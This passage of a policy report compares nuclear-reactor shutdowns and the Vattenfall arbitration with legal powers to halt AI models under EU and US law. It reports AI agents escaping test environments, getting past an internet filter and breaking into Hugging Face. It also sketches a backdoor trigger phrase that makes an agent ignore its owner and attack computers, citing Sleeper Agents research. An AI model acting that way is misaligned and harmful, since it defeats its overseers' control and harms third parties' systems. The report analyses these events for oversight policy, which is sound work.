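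### Whether the arbitration raised the price

Members of the Bundestag's environment committee asked whether the treaty claim had increased the payment to Vattenfall. BMU answered that the arbitration had "no influence" on the amount, which followed from the two rulings of the Constitutional Court.

The best evidence that the arbitration did not raise Vattenfall's compensation is that RWE, which had no treaty claim, received the same €33.22 per megawatt-hour. The payments also match the losses that the court had identified, and Vattenfall's came to about 30 per cent of what it had reportedly demanded in Washington. But the comparison with RWE is weaker than it looks, because the court had objected to unequal treatment among the four companies, so the government could hardly have paid Vattenfall more per megawatt-hour than RWE. If the threat of an award made officials more generous towards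 Vattenfall, RWE would have benefited too. The judges had set no price, the method of calculation was in dispute, and the government wanted to close all the cases at once. The arbitration may well have influenced how much it was willing to pay, though nothing published shows the size of the effect.

### The ruling of September 2021 and Germany's exit

On 2 September 2021, after the contract was signed but before the law took effect, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Republic of Moldova v Komstroy* that Article 26 of the Energy Charter Treaty does not apply to disputes between an EU state and an investor from another EU state, a question *Achmea* had left open. The case involved Moldova and a Ukrainian energy supplier, neither of them in the EU, but it reached the court because the arbitrators had sat in Paris and a French court had asked for guidance.

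A court in the EU would therefore have had to refuse to enforce an award for Vattenfall, although Vattenfall might still have pursued German assets elsewhere, such as in the United States. If the talks had lasted another six months, Germany would have negotiated from a stronger position. The tribunal recorded the end of the case in November 2021.

Germany gave notice in December 2022 that it was leaving the Energy Charter Treaty, mainly because it saw the treaty as an obstacle to climate policy, and its membership ended a year later. A "sunset clause" protects existing investments for another 20 years, in Germany's case until December 2043. In June 2024 the EU and 26 of its members declared that investors from one EU state could not rely on this clause against another. Under EU case law, a Swedish company today could therefore not bring a claim like Vattenfall's, but a Japanese or British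 investor with older energy assets in Germany still could.

### What the case does not establish

The parties settled before a tribunal decided whether closing the reactors broke the treaty, and the €1.4 billion came from a German statute that carried out German judgments. The case therefore does not prove that arbitrators punished a country for leaving nuclear power, as opponents of investment treaties might claim, or that arbitrators respect a state's freedom to regulate, as defenders might.

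The case also does not show how a tribunal would have valued the closed reactors, or whether a government may close a whole class of plants for a risk it already knew about. Its one published ruling of general interest concerns jurisdiction, and the EU's highest court has since taken the opposite view.

### Do treaty claims deter governments?

Critics argue that a government facing a claim for billions, and legal costs in the tens of millions even if it wins, may weaken a safety measure or never adopt it. They call this effect "regulatory chill".

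Nikos Lavranos, an investment lawyer, rejected this charge in *The German Constitutional Court Judgment in the Vattenfall case* (2016), three weeks after the judgment. He argued that investment treaties give investors nothing special and that tribunals apply much the same principles as the German judges had. He expected the Vattenfall tribunal to reach a similar result in a detailed award.

The arbitral tribunal never issued an award. He overstated the similarity by describing the judgment as requiring compensation for expropriation, when the Bundesverfassungsgericht had held that there was no expropriation. The difference affects how much the state has to pay. Vattenfall demanded more than three times what it received from the government, which also suggests that it expected more from the tribunal in Washington than from the court in Karlsruhe.

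The German halt is nonetheless poor evidence that treaty claims deter regulation. Germany had already faced such a claim from Vattenfall, brought in 2009 over a coal plant at Moorburg in Hamburg. The tribunal in that case recorded a settlement on 11 March 2011, the day of the Fukushima accident. Within a week the state ministries had ordered the oldest reactors shut down, including Brunsbüttel, which Vattenfall partly owned. Parliament then closed the plants without providing for compensation, and kept the closing dates throughout Vattenfall's nine-year arbitration over the nuclear exit.

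The Moorburg case supports the critics better. Vattenfall had claimed €1.4 billion over the strict conditions that Hamburg's environmental authority set on the plant's use of water from the Elbe, and the city eased those conditions under the settlement. This weakened a safeguard at one plant, which attracts far less attention than a national law.

How much a treaty adds depends on what domestic courts would award anyway. German courts had already required compensation for losses they considered unfair, so the treaty mainly offered a second chance and a higher measure of damages. The Netherlands is a harder case for Lavranos. In 2021 RWE used the same treaty against the Dutch government, claiming about €1.4 billion over a law that banned coal from power stations by 2030. A court in The Hague dismissed RWE's domestic claim in 2022, holding that the company should have foreseen such a ban, so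 the treaty was its only remaining hope of compensation. The Dutch kept the ban, and in 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the European rulings and declared RWE's arbitration inadmissible. RWE then dropped it.

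## What a halt of a whole class of AI systems would require

By December 2026 no government was known to have stopped every AI model that shared a suspected fault, as the NRC had done with the Babcock and Wilcox reactors. The United States came closest in June, when it made one developer take its two newest models offline for 18 days. An AI model of this kind is a large neural network. Anyone with enough computers and a copy of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, can run it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and answer customers' requests over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and adapt.

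### Three Mile Island as a model for AI

In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, who teaches public policy at UC San Diego, calls for AI developers to create something similar to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. American nuclear companies founded the institute in response to Three Mile Island, and through it experts from each company inspect the others' plants. Victor argues that regulation has to produce knowledge about new risks as well as binding rules and penalties, and that the institute succeeded because it limited itself to producing knowledge. In a KPBS interview, *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he described the nuclear companies as "hostages of each other", since one bad operator could destroy public confidence in all of them.

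Victor sits on the institute's advisory board, so he is not a detached judge of its record. His argument also depends on a credible threat of government intervention, which he thinks AI lacks. He wrote that companies police themselves partly because they fear that the government will otherwise step in, and that Washington seems to have lost the ability to do that credibly. The events of 1979 support his point about companies' motives, because Duke Power submitted its own restart terms while the commissioners were openly debating forced shutdowns. But neither Victor nor the officials and lawyers whose arguments about AI appear below discuss the 1979 shutdown orders or the German ones, so the parallels drawn from here on rest on the two histories alone.

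### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to creating a standing power to halt AI models. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The most capable count as models with systemic risk, and their developers have extra duties to test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

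| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission may demand documents and information from a developer |
| 92 | It may test a model itself or through experts, and demand access to it |
| 93 | It may request a fix, or that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 94 | The developer is entitled to reasons and a hearing |
| 101 | The Commission may fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

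The official text of *Article 93* lets the European Commission request a measure "where necessary and appropriate". To request that a developer reduce a risk, the Commission also needs a test under Article 92 that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on restricting or recalling a model has no such condition. Read literally, the article would let the Commission take a model off the market on weaker evidence than it needs to ask the developer to reduce a risk. A court would probably not accept that, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate. Hesse lost over Biblis partly on proportionality grounds.

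The article uses the word "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. The largest possible fine is 3% of a company's annual turnover, or about 11 days' worth, which may be less than it would earn by leaving a popular model on sale. The procedure in Article 94 comes from the EU's general rules on unsafe products. The authority has to give exact reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first, but then has to hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure.

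The known uses so far are requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group concerned safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October.

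On 11 September a journalist asked the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about incidents in which OpenAI's models had acted outside their limits, and he replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on the developers' word, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. The NRC began in much the same way in April 1979, when it issued bulletins with questions while the plants kept running.

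Since 2 December 2026, an EU statute has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The legislature defined this class of systems by what they do and, like the German parliament in 2011, did not have to show a fault in any particular system.

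### The American halt of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. A trusted partner of the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards meant to stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks.

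Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) described both accounts and found the facts unclear.

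The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one named company to obtain an export licence. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible, but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, was more sceptical. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied to all foreign nationals. The essay also doubted that answering a user's question releases any technology, because the user never sees the weights. Like Germany's ministers in 2011, the department had stretched an existing power to a case its drafters had not foreseen.

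A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on these questions. Similarly, the short halt at Biblis ended before judges could decide whether it was lawful.

The choice of models was also disputable. It made sense to treat Fable and Mythos together because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explained. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable skills. If those skills were the danger, the class was too narrow. Anthropic, however, argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

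The models came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), and on 30 June his department lifted the controls on both models. This resembles the low-power licences of 1980, which let a few reactors run at a level where mistakes could do less damage. With Mythos, though, the government chose who could use the model, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to officials "picking the customers".

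### What other American law allows

The US government has no general power to order an AI model shut down. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences before release. Several bills would change the law. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), one of them, a Senate draft, would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

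The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, is the most specific proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its terms. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. A developer that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day, a much stronger threat than the EU's single fine. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, but it excludes incidents during structured testing. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform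 for sharing models. The break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would stop developers from training or modifying any system above 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department was staffed and had issued safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Systems already on the market could apparently keep running. This is close to the NRC's licensing pause, and it raises the question of how a halt should end, which split the Kemeny commission. The halt's length would depend on how fast Congress funded the department and officials wrote the rules. Both bills were still in committee this autumn. Democrats won both houses in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation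 In The New Congress* (2026) described the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under a divided government.

State AI laws mainly require developers to disclose information. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and the state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, and Illinois's law appears to be as well. Such reports would help a regulator find a dangerous fault, but the laws do not let a state official stop the model, whereas section 19(3) lets a German supervisor stop a reactor.

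### The pauses the companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work after their models escaped from test environments. OpenAI wrote in its September post "Path to Astra" that it had put a two-week pause on the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

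On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. At the end of the month OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model.

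These pauses resemble the first days of the 1979 halt, when the Sacramento utility shut down Rancho Seco before the commissioners had voted. In both cases companies stopped voluntarily, knew the technical problem better than the regulator did, and had reason to expect to be forced to stop if they did nothing. The NRC then made the reactor shutdowns binding through confirmatory orders, but nobody did the same for the AI companies' pauses. Each AI company chose what to stop, decided when it was safe to continue, and could change its mind. The AI pauses also applied mostly to training and testing, while models already on sale kept running, so in this respect they were closer to the licensing pause than to the Babcock and Wilcox shutdowns.

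OpenAI had to announce its broader pause less than a month after restarting its largest run. An outside inspector might not have caught the problem, since Arkansas Nuclear One had to shut down again two days after the NRC released it. But an inspector could have compared the new safeguards with a list that somebody else had approved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Victor compared this to the nuclear institute's work but thought it lacked the necessary independence.

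European law has a close equivalent of the confirmatory order. Under Article 93, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. The American government came closer to this arrangement in June than in September. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases, and to report malicious activity. An inspector could not mark any of these commitments as finished, as one could with the five actions at Rancho Seco.

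### A fault in one model and suspected in its relatives

Suppose a developer trains a large model, publishes its weights, and sells an agent built on it. Forty other companies download the weights and adapt them for their own products. A tester then discovers that when the agent reads a certain phrase on a web page, it ignores its owner's instructions and tries to break into other computers. Nobody knows whether the fault came from the original training, in which case all forty companies' products may have it, or from later training that only the agent received.

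A model adapted from a faulty one could carry the same fault, even if its new owner had tested and retrained it carefully. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger, and found that ordinary safety training often failed to remove the behaviour.

The best precedent for defining the class is the group of five reactors that the NRC closed on 13 March 1979 over a shared calculation error. The authority in this example would similarly include every model built from the published weights, regardless of seller or size. A computing threshold such as 10²⁵ operations would be easier to apply, but like the German cut-off at the end of 1980, it has no connection to the fault, so it could include unrelated large models and miss small ones that have the fault.

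**The legal basis.** In Europe the Commission could use Article 93 against the original developer, but probably not against most of the forty adapters. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original's computation. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, an adapter would have to use more than about 10²⁵, and typical adaptations use a tiny fraction of that. National authorities supervise most of the products built on other companies' models, so a complete halt could require decisions in up to 27 countries. To avoid a dispute like the one between Hesse and the federation, the Commission and the national authorities should settle who decides before they write to anyone.

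U.S. officials could send another export letter, but a developer that could check users' nationality would be free to keep serving Americans.

The authority would have better evidence than Hesse had. It could name the phrase, describe what the agent did, and cite the shared weights as the reason to suspect the other models that have them. That would distinguish the forty models from all others, whereas Hesse had been unable to distinguish Biblis from other reactors.

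Testing is also much easier than at a reactor, where nobody can deliberately cause a meltdown. Officials with access to all forty models could try the phrase on each within days. Any model that misbehaved would stay off, but one that did not react would be harder to judge, because a slightly different phrase might still work. The authority could not use that uncertainty to justify the halt for long. In 2011 the German orders stayed in force for a month after the Reactor Safety Commission delivered its report, and an authority that had finished its tests and found nothing would have the same weak grounds for continuing a halt.

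The missing hearing at Biblis suggests that the authority should sort the systems in the class by urgency. An agent already running inside customers' networks could do damage at any time, so the authority could stop it first and hear its owner afterwards. It could not justify delaying the hearing for an unreleased product, just as Hesse could not for Biblis B, which was under maintenance. Part of the hearing would have to be confidential, because publishing the phrase would show attackers how to use it.

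If a developer sued in the EU courts, the halt would continue unless the judges suspended it. The German rule is the opposite, so RWE could have restarted Biblis A on the day it sued. The EU rule makes a halt more effective but also increases the harm from a mistaken one, so the judges would need to hear urgent applications within days.

When the authority orders a halt, it should publish the conditions for restarting. They could include an explanation of how the fault arose, tests by someone other than the developer, a block on unapproved network access, and a person on call who can shut the agent down. The explanation should come before the restart, whereas the NRC let owners of Babcock and Wilcox reactors deliver their study of the control system afterwards. Filtering out the known phrase would be a quick repair, like Rancho Seco's provisional trip, and would leave the cause in place.

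Each owner should be able to leave the halt as soon as its own model passes, as the reactors did in 1979. A small company might lack the staff to run the tests, and a single end date for all forty would make the others wait for that company.

**Compensation.** The NRC paid the reactor owners nothing for the 1979 halt, and the AI Act has no compensation rule either. A developer could claim damages from the EU only if the Commission had seriously broken the law. The developer could hardly claim compensation for frustrated investments, as the German owners did, because no parliament had promised it years of sales. The German rules on revoking a licence also deny compensation to an operator whose own conduct gave cause for the revocation.

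The forty adapters have a more sympathetic case, since they neither caused the fault nor could easily have found it. To recover their losses, they would have to rely on their contracts with the developer, but licences for published weights usually exclude liability. Three Mile Island's owners could sue their supplier, and even they recovered only a small part of their losses. A government that wanted owners to report faults early might cover part of the adapters' losses during the first weeks, because a company that expects to bear the full cost of a halt has a reason not to report a fault.

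### Where the comparison with reactors is weak

The most serious objection is that nobody can recall copied weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos within hours because the weights had never left its servers. In the example, thousands of people might have the published weights on their own machines, where no order could control them. Arab 48 notes that an open licence does not by itself exempt a developer from the EU's rules. The Commission can therefore act against the developer, but it cannot delete the copies.

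How much this matters depends on who creates the danger. In the example, ordinary companies run the model and an outsider exploits it. Most of the companies would switch it off if the authority warned them, and the authority could also ask download sites and cloud providers to remove it. Some copies would keep running, but the risk would still fall sharply. If a model helps people make weapons, however, the danger comes from the same users who would refuse to delete it, so a halt after publication would achieve very little. The authority would have to act before the developer released the weights, just as the NRC could most safely hold back a new reactor before it had ever run.

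Another objection is that AI developers have no licence to suspend. A developer in Europe or the United States may release a model without permission, so the government, unlike the NRC, has to learn that the model exists, identify a legal power to stop it and prove its case. The June letter avoided this problem by imposing a licence requirement overnight on two named models. Anthropic complied but argued that blocking a release should follow a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", and Rozenshtein thought Congress would have to create that process.

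Lawmakers can give an authority the power to stop a product without licensing every product first, as the EU did. Without a licence, developers also have a weaker claim to compensation in one respect. Much of what Germany paid its utilities was for electricity volumes that a statute had granted them, and AI developers hold no comparable promise from the state. A licensing system would, however, give the regulator a list of models and their owners, and the regulator would have studied the models before anything went wrong.

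The remaining difficulty is deciding which models belong to a family. The nine licensed Babcock and Wilcox reactors were easy to locate when Unit 2 melted down. AI models are harder to trace because developers merge, compress and retrain them, and train some models on the output of others. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a model trained on another's output could pick up its traits even when the output was unrelated to those traits. The effect appeared when both models had the same starting point and largely disappeared when they did not. To find where a fault might have spread, a regulator would therefore need records of what each model started from and which models' output it was trained on, and many developers do not publish these.

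The nine reactors were not a uniform class. The NRC kept Davis-Besse in the halt although it lacked one of the five design features, and sent only bulletins to owners of other makes of reactor. An AI regulator could similarly stop models that share the original weights and order quick tests of models that only learned from those models' output. It could also put the burden of proof on a company that refused to reveal where its model came from, as the March 1979 orders did with the reactors' owners.
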